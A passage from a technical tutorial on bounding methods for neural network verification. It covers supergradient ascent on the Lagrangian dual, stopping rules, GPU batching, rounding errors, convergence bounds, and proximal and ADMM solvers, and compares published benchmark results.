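At ρ = (0, 0) the input has no effect on the objective, so the tie rule picks x = 1 and both entries of z_A are 1. For the first unit, z = −1 and z = 0 tie for the minimum, and it takes 0. The second unit reaches its minimum at z = 1. The two copies differ only in the first entry, so only the first multiplier changes.

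That first step lowers the bound from −1 to −1.5 even though it brings the multipliers closer to their best values, which can happen with a supergradient step. At (−0.5, 0) the two multipliers no longer cancel, so the input problem adds a penalty of 0.5 and x moves to −1. Both pairs of copies now disagree, the second by 2, so the next step changes both multipliers. That step brings the second to its best value, 0.5, but moves the first from its best value, −0.5, to −0.25. The third step returns the first to −0.5, and the bound reaches its maximum, −0.5.

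This run uses step sizes chosen to land exactly on the maximum. On a real network, the location of the maximum is not known in advance, so step sizes cannot be chosen this way.

### When to stop

Dvijotham et al. and Bunel et al. both call their methods anytime, since every iteration yields a valid bound. Storing the best bound so far makes early stopping more useful. If the toy run stopped after one step, the published algorithm would return −1.5, whereas the stored bound would be −1. Storing it takes almost no extra work because line 3 already computes q(ρ).

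In branch and bound, ascent usually stops once the stored bound reaches zero. This rule also works for subproblems whose splits contradict one another and leave the relaxation with no solution. Their dual function is unbounded above, so a successful ascent eventually pushes the bound above zero.

A zero supergradient would prove that the ascent had reached the maximum, but waiting for one is impractical because the supergradient computed at the maximum may not be zero. In the last row of the table, the bound is at its maximum, but the tie rule returns (−1, 0). Another step in that direction would lower the bound again.

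Most experiments fix the number of iterations. De Palma and colleagues suggest choosing it from a plot of the bound against the iteration count for the original problem, before any splits. The curve normally rises quickly, then flattens as the ascent nears the maximum. They set the limit near the bend, or "knee point", where further iterations start to improve the bound only slightly.

A limit chosen this way suits the top of the search tree, where a split often raises the bound a lot. Deeper in the tree, each split tends to gain less, and at some depth the verifier does better to spend its time on more iterations. De Palma and colleagues therefore prepare several settings with increasing iteration counts T₀ < T₁ < T₂ and so on, start with the smallest, and move from T_j to T_{j+1} when

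m < [L_{j+1}(r) − L_j(r)] · t_j/t_{j+1}.

Here m is a moving average of how much the bound rises from parent to child along the path to the subproblem with the lowest bound in the current batch. L_j(r) is the bound that setting j gives on a test subproblem r, and t_j is the time that setting takes. The test subproblem is the first one the search reaches at depth 4, so that the test reflects the effect of some splits.

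Suppose doubling the iterations doubles the time and raises the bound on r by 0.04. The right-hand side is then 0.02, and the verifier switches once splits gain less than 0.02 on average. The rule is only a rough guide because it uses one test subproblem to represent the whole tree, but it needs very little computation.

De Palma and colleagues tested the rule with their proximal solver, not with supergradient ascent. In their tables, mean verification time on the Wide network fell from 230 to 166 seconds, a 28% reduction, though they describe it as 40%. The reductions on Base and Deep were 6% and 8%.

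### Batching on a graphics processor

A single ascent on a network of a few thousand units leaves most of a GPU idle, so verifiers usually run many at once, just as training processes images in batches. The problems in a batch share the network's weights, but each has its own multipliers and intermediate bounds.

When a verifier computes intermediate bounds for a layer, it solves one problem for each unit's lower bound and another for its upper bound. These problems are all independent, so a layer of 100 units gives a batch of 200.

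Branch and bound adds a second source of parallel work. De Palma and colleagues take the B subproblems with the lowest bounds, split each in two, and bound the 2B children together. B ranged from 100 to 1,600 in their experiments. When they also recomputed the children's intermediate bounds, a single batch contained up to 45,000 bound computations.

Memory limits batch size. Jaeckle and colleagues note that the update needs less memory than the intermediate bounds and the supergradient, so Adam's running averages do not reduce the possible batch size. Their paper gives inconsistent batch sizes. The main text gives 1,600 subproblems for supergradient ascent on Base, 900 on Deep and 350 on Wide, while an appendix gives 300 for all experiments. The discrepancy matters when comparing running times, because a larger batch can make the same algorithm faster on the same hardware.

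Batching also makes stopping less flexible. If all the ascents in a batch run for the same number of iterations, subproblems whose bounds reach zero early stay in the batch until the others finish. De Palma and colleagues observe that nobody can tell in advance how tight the bounds need to be for a mixed batch, which is one reason they adjusted the iteration count during the search.

### Rounding errors

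Weak duality holds in exact arithmetic, but a graphics processor usually calculates in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Each bound is a sum over thousands of units, and each addition can introduce a small rounding error. When the computed bound is 0.0000001, the true dual value may be slightly below zero, and the verifier would then accept an invalid proof.

In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), Tsao and Talbot looked for such errors in existing verifiers. They took nine instances from a benchmark of the 2025 verification competition and switched off the attack algorithms, so that each tool had to rely on its bounds and its search. On two of the nine, α,β-CROWN running on a CPU reported a proof although other tools found counterexamples. On a GPU, it repeated one of these errors and gave no verdict on the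 other instance. The GPU version of PyRAT, another verifier, reported false proofs on both instances.

Tsao and Talbot attribute these errors to rounding, but their experiment does not rule out ordinary software bugs. α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark with its competition settings, which included attacks. The attacks may have found the counterexamples before the faulty part of the search began.

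The standard protection is directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyTorch, the library behind many verifiers, gives no control over the rounding direction. PyRAT's CPU version uses directed rounding, but solved only one of the nine instances within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot built a solver, JET, which rounds safely on a GPU. It gave no wrong answers, but settled only two instances, both by finding a counterexample.

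Because every ρ gives a valid bound, rounding errors during supergradient ascent can only lead to worse multipliers. A verifier can therefore run the whole ascent in single precision, then evaluate q once more at the stored multipliers with directed rounding, and discard the subproblem only if that value is still non-negative. The intermediate bounds also need directed rounding, since a triangle relaxation built on bounds that are slightly too narrow may exclude values that the network can reach.

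## Diagnosing slow convergence

When the bound stops rising, the ascent has either reached the maximum or become stuck below it. A plot of bound against iteration looks flat in both cases, so it needs a second line marking the maximum. On a few test problems, a linear programming solver can compute this maximum exactly by solving the triangle relaxation.

A faster substitute is the output at any point that satisfies the relaxation's constraints, since q never exceeds it. Running an input from C forward through the network gives such a point if each ambiguous unit's output is placed on the upper edge of its triangle where c is positive and on the lower edges where c is negative. In the toy network, x = 0 gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which equals the maximum of q. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020) built a solver on such points in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization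 problems*. It uses gradient descent to improve the input and the position of each unit's output between the two edges. Every iteration gives both an upper and a lower limit on the relaxation's optimum, so the remaining gap can be added directly to the plot.

It also helps to plot the current bound, not just the best so far, because the best-so-far curve hides every step that lowered the bound.

### Steps that lower the bound

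The dual function q is piecewise linear when C is a box. At an edge where several linear pieces meet, the ascent follows the slope of one piece, and another piece may fall in that direction. The toy network shows how badly this can go. With a constant step size of 0.5 and the larger z at ties, the run is:

| Step | ρ | Supergradient | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (−0.5, 0) | (1, 2) | −1.5 |
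| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0) | (1, 2) | −1.5 |

Step 3 returns to the multipliers of step 1, so the bound alternates between −1.5 and −2 and never gets back to its starting value.

A supergradient promises something weaker than a rise. Write ρ* for the best multipliers and q* for the maximum. The inequality that defines a supergradient then gives

g·(ρ* − ρ) ≥ q* − q(ρ),

so g always makes an acute angle with the direction to the maximum. A short enough step brings the multipliers closer to ρ*, even if it lowers the bound. Any step size below 2(q* − q(ρ))/‖g‖² is short enough. At (−0.5, 0) this limit is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, and the step of 0.5 overshoots.

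To be sure of raising the bound, a direction has to suit every supergradient at the current point. If the multipliers move in a direction d of length 1, the bound initially changes at the rate

min g·d over all supergradients g at ρ.

The steepest ascent direction makes this minimum as large as possible. By a standard duality argument, it is the direction of the supergradient with the smallest norm. At (0, 0) in the toy network, the input can be any x in [−1, 1] and the first unit's z_B can be any a in [−1, 0], while the second unit's z_B must be 1. The supergradients are all the vectors (a − x, 1 − x). The shortest has a = 0 and x = 0.5, which gives (−0.5, 0.5), and a step of size 1 along it reaches the maximum. The tie rule gives (−1, 0), whose inner product with another supergradient at the same point, (1, 2), is −1, and the bound falls at a rate of 1 in that direction.

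This is the simplest sense in which one ascent direction can be better than another, but it is hard to use on a real network. Finding the smallest-norm supergradient means solving a quadratic program over all the tied solutions in every layer at once, and that program can be nearly as large as the relaxation itself. Away from an edge there is only one supergradient, so the ordinary step already follows the steepest direction, but it may still do badly. For example, the only supergradient at (−0.5, 0) is (1, 2). Along it the bound rises from −1.5 to about −0.67 at a step size of 1/6, where it meets an edge and starts to fall. The direction (0, 1) is slightly less steep at first, with a slope of 2 instead of about 2.24, but the bound rises along it all the way to the maximum. A useful direction therefore has to account for the pieces that the multipliers are about to enter.

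Small steps follow such a direction on average. With a constant step size of 1/800, the toy run from (0, 0) settles into a pattern of four supergradients: (−1, 0), (1, 2), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average, (−0.5, 0.5), is the smallest-norm supergradient. The zigzag therefore moves in the right direction, but it takes 800 steps to go as far as one well-chosen step. Adam does some of this averaging within each update, because it uses a running average of past supergradients.

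A plot of the dual bound against the iteration number may show a sawtooth pattern. Rerunning the ascent with steps a tenth as long helps to identify the cause. If the teeth shrink and the curve levels off at a higher value, the original steps were too long. If the teeth shrink but the curve climbs about ten times more slowly, the ascent is zigzagging along an edge of the dual function, and shortening the steps further will not speed it up.

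### The worst-case number of steps

The same inequality shows how long an ascent with suitable steps can take. Let R be the distance from the starting multipliers to ρ*, and let G be an upper limit on the length of any supergradient. One step of size s_t changes the squared distance to ρ* as follows:

‖ρ_{t+1} − ρ*‖² = ‖ρ_t − ρ*‖² − 2s_t g_t·(ρ* − ρ_t) + s_t²‖g_t‖².

The product g_t·(ρ* − ρ_t) is at least as large as the current gap, q* − q(ρ_t). Adding up all the steps, and using the fact that a squared distance is never negative, gives

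2 Σ s_t (q* − q(ρ_t)) ≤ R² + G² Σ s_t².

The smallest gap cannot exceed the weighted average of all the gaps, so

best gap ≤ (R² + G² Σ s_t²) / (2 Σ s_t).

For T equal steps, the right-hand side is smallest at s = R/(G√T), where it equals RG/√T. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes at most about (RG/ε)² steps, and each additional decimal place of accuracy multiplies this bound by 100.

The formula also explains two ways a step-size schedule can fail. With a constant step size s, the right-hand side never falls below G²s/2, no matter how many steps are taken. If the steps shrink so fast that their sum is finite, the term containing R² does not go to zero, and the ascent may stall before reaching the maximum.

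In the toy network, R² = 0.5 when ascent starts at zero. Each entry of a supergradient lies between −2 and 2, so G² = 8. To guarantee a gap of 0.01, the formula requires 40,000 steps of size 0.00125, or 1/800. The zigzag run uses the same step size and reaches that gap after 784 steps.

The guarantee is even less useful on real networks. If each of the Wide network's 6,244 multipliers starts only 0.01 from its best value, and no two copies ever differ by more than 1, then R² is about 0.62, G² is 6,244, and reaching a gap of 0.01 takes up to 39 million steps. By comparison, De Palma and colleagues used 160 steps in branch and bound.

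Better analysis cannot improve the guarantee in general. *Convex Optimization* (2014) credits the first lower bounds for black-box methods, which learn about a function only by querying its value and a supergradient at chosen points, to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983, and follows a simpler presentation by Nesterov. Nesterov constructed a function on which any method that moves along combinations of the supergradients it has seen still has a gap of at least RG/(2(2 + √(N+1))) after N evaluations. Drori and Teboulle later raised this lower bound to RG/√(N+1), as *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods* (2023) recounts. According to *Subgradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Functions with Adversarial Errors* (2025), equal steps of size R/(G√(N+1)) guarantee a gap no larger than this, so in the worst case plain ascent with the right constant step size is as good as any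 method of its class.

The functions used to prove these lower bounds need at least roughly as many variables as the method takes steps. The dual function of a network with thousands of multipliers has enough variables, but that does not make it one of the hard cases, and the toy run beat its guarantee by a factor of 50.

Plotting the gap between the bound and the dual optimum against the number of steps T shows whether a run is converging at the worst-case rate of 1/√T. At that rate, the gap follows a straight line with a slope of −1/2 when both axes are logarithmic. If the gap instead shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is much faster, the line is straight when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

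### Using what the verifier knows

A verifier has the formula for q, so it can do better than a black-box method by using an estimate of the maximum, the piecewise linearity of q, or the structure of the inner minimisation.

The Polyak step, named after the mathematician Boris Polyak, uses the maximum. Its size is

s = (q* − q(ρ))/‖g‖²,

which minimises the guaranteed squared distance to ρ* after the step. From (0, 0) in the toy network, the bounds are −1, −1.5, −0.7, −0.7, −0.54, −0.54 and −0.508, so the gap is below 0.01 after six steps. The gap shrinks by a factor of five every two steps once the initial fall is over.

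On a real network q* is unknown, but in branch and bound it can be replaced by 0, because the bound only has to reach zero. The argument above then shows that, if the maximum is at least zero, the best bound comes within RG/√T of zero after T steps. If the maximum is negative, the bound cannot reach the target, so the steps stay too long and the curve keeps oscillating.

The geometric convergence in the toy run comes from a property called sharpness. A piecewise linear concave function falls away from its maximum at no less than some fixed rate μ, so

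q* − q(ρ) ≥ μ × (distance from ρ to the nearest maximum).

For the toy network, μ is 1/√2. Each Polyak step then multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − μ²/G² = 15/16, and 165 steps guarantee a gap of 0.01.

| Ascent on the toy network from (0, 0) | Steps that guarantee a gap of 0.01 | Steps actually taken |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steps of 0.00125 | 40,000 | 784 |
| Polyak steps | 165 | 6 |
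| Smallest-norm supergradient, step size 1 | – | 1 |

Linear programs are sharp in a related sense. *Faster First-Order Primal-Dual Methods for Linear Programming using Restarts and Sharpness* (2021) proves that several methods that update multipliers and original variables together, including the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), converge geometrically if they restart at suitable moments. It also proves that no method of this type can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

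The geometric rate is only useful if μ is not tiny. For linear programs, the usual estimate relies on the Hoffman constant, which measures how far a point can be from satisfying a system of inequalities when it violates them only slightly. *Computational Guarantees for Restarted PDHG for LP based on "Limiting Error Ratios" and LP Sharpness* (2023) explains that this constant is typically extremely large, because it covers every possible right-hand side of the inequalities, not just the one in the problem being solved. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) adds that the resulting rates can be too loose to explain how well these algorithms perform in practice. PDHG may perform less well on verification problems. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues tried an in-house version on theirs, and it had not converged after 100,000 iterations. They did this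 a year before the paper on restarts, so their result is not evidence against the restarted versions.

Smoothing uses the structure of the inner minimisation. The survey *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes Nesterov's 2003 observation that practical functions are seldom black boxes. Many are the maximum of simple functions over a known set, and q has the same form with a minimum instead. Adding a small curved term to the inner minimisation gives it a single solution that changes gradually with ρ. This rounds off the edges of q, so accelerated gradient methods apply. More curvature makes the function easier to optimise but less accurate, and with the best trade-off the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε². If the curved term treats each unit separately, the inner problem still splits into small pieces. The smoothed value can lie above q, so the verifier must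 evaluate the original q at the final multipliers to get a valid bound.

### One layer per step

Depth can slow the ascent too. The argument here is a derivation from the formulas for the inner minimisation, not a published measurement.

The supergradient at layer k is z_{B,k} − z_{A,k}. The copy z_{B,k} minimises an expression whose coefficients are ρ_k and c_k = W_{k+1}ᵀρ_{k+1}, so it depends only on the multipliers of layers k and k + 1. The copy z_{A,k} equals W_k y_{k−1} + b_k, and the activations y_{k−1} depend in the same way on ρ_{k−1} and ρ_k. The supergradient at layer k therefore depends only on the multipliers of layers k − 1, k and k + 1. Changing a multiplier in one layer affects the next update only in that layer and its immediate neighbours. Adam does not change this, because it treats every multiplier separately.

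Information travels at half that speed in the older dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. The supergradient for μ_k depends on μ_k, λ_{k−1} and λ_k, and the one for λ_k depends on λ_k, μ_k and μ_{k+1}. A change in μ_{k+1} therefore takes two updates to affect μ_k, because it must first change λ_k.

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues use a small linear program to show how such locality can slow convergence. The task is to maximise x_n over variables x₁ to x_n, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and no variable may exceed the one before it. The solution sets every variable to 1. The objective involves only x_n and each constraint links only two neighbours, so methods such as PDHG, starting from zero, need at least n − 1 iterations before x₁ moves. Their own solver can find the solution in one iteration if its step is long enough, because backpropagation carries the objective along the whole chain of variables.

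In verification, the length of the chain is the number of layers, which is usually small. If all multipliers start at zero, the output weights first influence ρ₁ after one update per hidden layer. The Deep network of the OVAL benchmark has five hidden layers, so this takes five of the 160 updates. Initializing the multipliers by bound propagation avoids this delay, since its backward pass has already gone through every layer.

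Locality can slow convergence more in later iterations, because the best multipliers in each layer depend on those in neighbouring layers, and a correction may have to travel back and forth many times. The derivation does not establish how many. A graph neural network that exchanges messages across the whole network before each update avoids this restriction.

This delay is easier to see in each layer's multipliers than in the bound. If the multipliers start at zero, the bound may stay flat or move erratically for the first few iterations, and for longer in deeper networks. After a branch-and-bound split with the intermediate bounds kept fixed, a plot of how far each layer's multipliers have moved should show the change spreading outwards from the split layer. If the changes have reached every layer and the bound still rises slowly, the initial delay is not the cause.

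### Slow compared with what

Jaeckle and colleagues introduce their learned method by saying that supergradient ascent "is known to be quite slow", but they give no citation or measurement there. Whether the remark is fair depends on what supergradient ascent is compared with.

Bunel, Hinder and colleagues did measure convergence, on the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. They ran the published solver with Adam for up to 500 iterations on CIFAR-10 networks and let it stop as soon as its bound matched the final bound of their own solver. Their solver stopped after 50 iterations or once its relative gap fell below 1%. For ReLU networks trained on adversarial examples, they report:

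| Network | Hidden units | Stopped early, supergradient | Mean iterations, supergradient | Stopped early, new solver | Mean iterations, new solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 100 | 37% | 384 | 73% | 18 |
| Small | 8,308 | 0% | 500 | 97% | 9 |
| Medium | 46,912 | 63% | 284 | 100% | 5 |

An iteration took roughly the same time with either solver, so these differences are large. (The Medium row contradicts the paper's statement that the supergradient solver never reached the target on networks larger than Tiny.) The supergradient solver's bounds were also looser. On the Small network, the average upper bound on the largest possible violation was 743 with interval arithmetic, 544 with the supergradient solver and 435 with the new solver. After 500 iterations, the supergradient solver had made about two thirds of the available improvement on the Small network and less than a third on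 the Tiny network.

The researchers' example curve for the Medium network, with a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU, shows the supergradient bound on a plateau while the new solver converges within a few iterations. They suspect that the older dual is extremely non-smooth, but they did not test this, and their step sizes could also explain the plateau. The step size began at 0.01 and fell by a factor of ten every 100 iterations. With Adam, each multiplier could therefore move only about 1.0 in the first 100 iterations and about 0.11 in all later ones, so a plateau after that point could mean that the multipliers had almost stopped moving. Restarting from the plateau with the original step size would settle the matter, because a further rise in the bound would show that the schedule had caused the plateau. The supergradient solver also lacked the good starting point that bound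 propagation provides, and the researchers attribute its large initial gap to poor initial values.

Slow convergence does not always matter. The same paper repeated the test on networks trained to have tight interval bounds. The supergradient solver again ran to its limit on most problems for the larger networks, and it reached the target on only 3% of problems for the Medium ReLU network. But the interval bounds were already close to the relaxation's optimum, so even a perfect optimiser would have improved them very little.

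Results for the decomposition are more favourable, at least given enough time. The iterative methods of De Palma and colleagues took about a thousand times as long as CROWN, but a few iterations eliminated the loosest bounds that CROWN produced, and running the methods longer improved the average bound considerably. Computing the exact optimum with Gurobi took far longer than either.

Inside branch and bound, the factor of a thousand all but disappears. Dividing the mean verification times of De Palma and colleagues on the OVAL benchmark by the mean numbers of subproblems gives the time per subproblem:

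| Network | Bound propagation | Supergradient ascent | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.3 ms (66% timeouts) | 5.3 ms (19%) | 193 ms (25%) |
| Wide | 4.1 ms (84%) | 7.6 ms (12%) | 452 ms (17%) |
| Deep | 5.4 ms (53%) | 15.4 ms (3%) | 923 ms (7%) |

Ascent took only 1.6 to 2.9 times as long per subproblem as propagation, probably because every method also had to choose splits and recompute intermediate bounds, and because large batches used the GPU efficiently. Ascent reduced the share of properties that timed out from more than half to less than a fifth. Gurobi took 37 to 60 times as long per subproblem as ascent, but part of that difference comes from the hardware, since Gurobi ran on six CPU cores and the other methods ran on a GPU.

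Plain subgradient steps have also been enough for a harder relaxation. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) applies a subgradient method to the dual of a semidefinite relaxation, which is tighter than the triangle relaxation. For a network with n neurons, the method needs memory proportional to n and a fixed number of forward and backward passes per iteration, while standard interior-point solvers need memory proportional to n⁴ and time proportional to n⁶. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the method proved 88% of test images robust, compared with 1% for linear relaxations. On a CIFAR-10 network, it proved 40% robust, compared with 6%. The researchers stopped as soon as the bound was tight enough, and they suggest that more refined first-order methods might converge faster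 or more reliably.

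## Proximal steps and other hand-designed remedies

Supergradient ascent zigzags because the inner minimisation always returns corners. When the multipliers cross an edge of the dual function, a pre-activation jumps from one corner of its triangle to another, or the input jumps across its box, and the update changes direction. Several remedies make the inner solution move gradually instead. One is a proximal solver, which Bunel and colleagues introduced along with the decomposition. De Palma and colleagues later tested it on more networks.

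### The proximal step

A proximal method finds the next multipliers by solving a small optimisation problem:

ρ_{t+1} = argmax over ρ of [q(ρ) − (η/2)‖ρ − ρ_t‖²].

The second term penalises distance from the current multipliers ρ_t, and the proximal weight η sets the penalty's size. An exact proximal step never lowers the bound, because staying at ρ_t incurs no penalty and gives q(ρ_t).

In the toy network, a step from (0, 0) along the steepest ascent direction leads to (−a, a). For a up to 0.5, the bound there is −1 + a and the penalty is ηa², so the best choice is a = 1/(2η) whenever η is at least 1. With η = 1, a single step reaches the maximum, −0.5. With η = 2, the first step goes only halfway, to (−0.25, 0.25), where the bound is −0.75, and a second step reaches the maximum.

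At the new multipliers, the slope of q must balance the slope of the penalty, so

ρ_{t+1} = ρ_t + g/η,

where g is a supergradient at ρ_{t+1}. Ordinary ascent uses a supergradient at ρ_t. The proximal step therefore takes account of the linear pieces that the multipliers are about to enter, which ordinary ascent cannot do.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The formula for g is no use on its own, since nobody knows the supergradient at a point not yet found. The solver gets round this by working with the network's internal values. The proximal problem maximises over ρ the result of a minimisation over those values, and because the triangle relaxation is convex, the two operations can change places. For fixed internal values, the best multipliers are then ρ_t + (z_B − z_A)/η. Substituting them leaves a minimisation of

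L = z_{A,n} + Σ ρ_k·(z_{B,k} − z_{A,k}) + Σ ‖z_{B,k} − z_{A,k}‖²/(2η_k),

with ρ fixed at its current value and both sums running over the hidden layers. This is the augmented Lagrangian, the ordinary Lagrangian plus a squared penalty on the disagreement between copies. Each layer may have its own weight η_k, although the published experiments use the same weight for all layers.

One iteration minimises L and then updates the multipliers:

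ρ_k ← ρ_k + (z_{B,k} − z_{A,k})/η_k.

This looks like a supergradient step of size 1/η_k, but the copies come from a different minimisation. Ordinary ascent needs only the corners of each triangle, whereas the minimum of L can also lie on an edge or inside. At the toy network's best multipliers, (−0.5, 0.5), the minimum of L has x = 0 and all copies of the pre-activations at 0. The second unit's output is 0.5, in the middle of its upper edge. The copies agree, so the multipliers don't change. At the same point, the tie rule of ordinary ascent returned (−1, 0), which would have moved them away.

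If the solver stops minimising L before reaching the minimum, the value of L is above that minimum, so it is not a safe lower bound. The solver gets a safe bound by evaluating q at its final multipliers.

### The Frank–Wolfe inner loop

The squared terms tie each layer to the next, and no formula gives the minimum of L. The solver approximates the minimum with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm (also called the conditional gradient method). Each step replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, minimises that approximation over the allowed set, and moves part of the way towards the minimiser. The allowed set is convex, so the algorithm never leaves it and needs no projection.

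Minimising the linear approximation is the same corner problem as in supergradient ascent, with different multipliers. In place of ρ_k it uses

r_k = ρ_k + (z_{B,k} − z_{A,k})/η_k,

which are the multipliers that the update would produce if the inner loop stopped now. Anyone who has implemented supergradient ascent therefore already has the main routine.

The solver processes one group of constraints at a time, from the input to the output. For group k, let w_{B,k} and w_{A,k+1} be the corner solution. The solver moves z_{B,k} and z_{A,k+1} a fraction γ of the way towards it. Along this line L is quadratic in γ, so the best fraction has a closed form:

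γ = [r_k·(z_{B,k} − w_{B,k}) − r_{k+1}·(z_{A,k+1} − w_{A,k+1})] / [‖z_{B,k} − w_{B,k}‖²/η_k + ‖z_{A,k+1} − w_{A,k+1}‖²/η_{k+1}],

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The input group has no z_B, so its terms in z_B disappear. For the last group, r_n = −1 and the squared term for the output is absent. (When De Palma and colleagues list the gradients of L, they print the index k on the multiplier belonging to z_{A,k+1}. It should be k + 1.)

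Supergradient ascent needs a schedule of step sizes because a step may lower the bound. The proximal solver is attractive in practice because its inner loop computes the best step in closed form each time, though the user still has to choose η.

On the toy network with η = 1, the inner loop starts from the solution of the ordinary corner problem at (0, 0), which has x = 1, z_A = (1, 1) and z_B = (0, 1). The multipliers r are therefore (−1, 0), and the corner problem for the input returns x = −1. The formula gives γ = 2/8, so x moves a quarter of the way from 1 to −1, to 0.5. Now r is (−0.5, 0.5), and the hidden units are already at their best values for this r. The update adds z_B − z_A = (−0.5, 0.5) to the multipliers, and the bound reaches its maximum after one inner pass.

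Processing the layers in order also reduces the delay described under "One layer per step". Each group uses the values just computed for the group before it, so a change near the input can affect every later layer within one pass, though changes still travel back toward the input only one layer per pass. Unlike in supergradient ascent, the layers can't be processed in parallel.

### Choosing η

A small η allows large updates but makes the inner problem harder. Starting the toy network at (0, 0) and updating the multipliers once gives these bounds:

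| η | Exact proximal step | One inner pass | Two inner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −5.2 | −0.84 |

With η = 0.1, an exact step would reach the maximum, but one inner pass leaves too much disagreement between the copies. The update then multiplies the remaining error by ten.

De Palma and colleagues explain that a high η makes the problem more strongly convex and therefore quicker to solve. That describes the problem in ρ, where the penalty has weight η/2. In L the squared term has weight 1/(2η), so a high η makes the objective closer to linear. This makes Frank–Wolfe's linear approximation more accurate, and its standard error guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/η. If η is so large that the multipliers stay within one linear piece of q, the proximal step is a supergradient step of size 1/η.

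An exact proximal step is guaranteed not to lower the bound. If the bound falls after an update without momentum, the inner minimisation was too rough, and a higher η or more inner passes should help. If the bound rises steadily but very slowly, η is probably too high.

The published settings use two inner passes. When only bounds are computed, η rises linearly from 10 to 500, so the multipliers take larger steps at first and smaller ones later. Inside branch and bound, where the parent's multipliers already provide a good starting point, η stays at 100.

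Momentum can speed up the updates further. The solver keeps a running direction π and replaces the update with

π ← μπ + (z_B − z_A)/η,  ρ ← ρ + π.

Here μ is the momentum coefficient, which both papers set to 0.3 when computing bounds alone and to zero in branch and bound. Momentum changes the augmented Lagrangian only by a constant, so the inner loop stays the same. If successive disagreements are equal, the steps grow to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, times their normal length.

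Momentum also removes the guarantee that exact steps never lower the bound. On the toy network with η = 1, the first step reaches the maximum, where the disagreement is zero. But in the second step, momentum still adds 0.3 × (−0.5, 0.5), which moves the multipliers to (−0.65, 0.65) and lowers the bound to −0.65. A solver with momentum should therefore store the best bound it has found, as supergradient ascent does.

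### The comparison on the OVAL benchmark

De Palma and colleagues put several bounding methods into the same branch-and-bound verifier and ran each on the 100 OVAL properties per network, with a limit of one hour per property. They gave DSG+ (ascent on the older dual) 260 iterations, supergradient ascent on the decomposition 160 and the proximal solver 100, so that each bound computation took roughly the same time. Gurobi solved the triangle relaxation exactly.

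| Method | Mean time, Base / Wide / Deep | Mean subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG+ | 813 / 639 / 257 s | 135,686 / 73,592 / 21,929 | 20% / 13% / 4% |
| Supergradient | 776 / 562 / 229 s | 147,347 / 74,274 / 14,851 | 19% / 12% / 3% |
| Proximal | 809 / 499 / 207 s | 166,478 / 80,704 / 18,140 | 20% / 10% / 3% |
| Gurobi | 1,352 / 1,237 / 783 s | 7,014 / 2,737 / 848 | 25% / 17% / 7% |

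Compared with supergradient ascent, the proximal solver reduced the mean time by 11% on Wide and 10% on Deep but increased it by 4% on Base. Timeouts explain much of this pattern, because each one counts as 3,600 seconds and so adds 36 seconds to a mean over 100 properties. On Base, the proximal solver timed out on one more property than supergradient ascent, and its mean was only 32 seconds higher. On Wide, it timed out on two fewer properties. The clearest evidence of a real gain is on Deep, where both methods timed out on three properties and the mean time over the solved ones fell from about 124 to 102 seconds.

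The proximal solver also bounded more subproblems than supergradient ascent on every network, so its gains did not come from a smaller search. It spent less time on each subproblem, about 11 milliseconds on Deep compared with 15 for supergradient ascent. The subproblem counts are a poor measure of how tight the bounds are, because a fast method bounds more subproblems before it times out.

The earlier experiment by Bunel and colleagues used 2,216 properties from the same collection, so one or two timeouts affect its results less. The proximal solver was faster on all three networks, but only by 1% to 3%. It also needed 7% to 18% fewer subproblems, which suggests that its bounds were somewhat tighter. Together, the two experiments suggest that the proximal solver has a small advantage.

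Gurobi's bounds were the tightest possible for this relaxation, and the verifier needed 21 to 29 times fewer subproblems with Gurobi than with the proximal solver. But verification with Gurobi took 1.7 times as long on Base and 3.8 times as long on Deep. Part of the reduction in subproblems again comes from timeouts, since a slow method explores less of the search tree within the one-hour limit.

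The same paper repeats the comparison on two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 activations. Replacing Gurobi with the proximal solver reduced the mean time from 1,314 to 842 seconds on the smaller network and from 1,461 to 1,249 seconds on the larger. Further changes to the verifier, including a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split, reduced these times to 211 and 667 seconds.

On the OVAL benchmark, the splitting rule alone affected running time much more than the choice between supergradient and proximal steps did. With the proximal solver in both cases, the new rule cut the mean times from 823, 524 and 234 seconds to 546, 247 and 32. Improving the search may therefore speed up a slow verifier more than switching to another solver for the same relaxation.

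### Splitting the problem further

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) also uses the augmented Lagrangian, but it minimises over one block of variables and then another, rather than over all internal values together, before updating the multipliers. *DeepSplit* (2021) applies this idea, known as operator splitting, to verification. It is designed to solve the convex relaxation to high accuracy by dividing it into smaller subproblems, many of which can be solved with exact formulas.

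In the toy network, the input forms one block and the hidden units the other. With η = 1 and z_B starting at (0, 1), the best x is the average of the two copies, 0.5. Minimising a one-variable quadratic over each hidden unit's triangle then leaves z_B at (0, 1), and the update gives the best multipliers, (−0.5, 0.5). With η = 0.1, one iteration gives a bound of −1, which does not improve on the starting bound. It is still far better than the −5.2 from one Frank–Wolfe pass, because ADMM minimises each block exactly.

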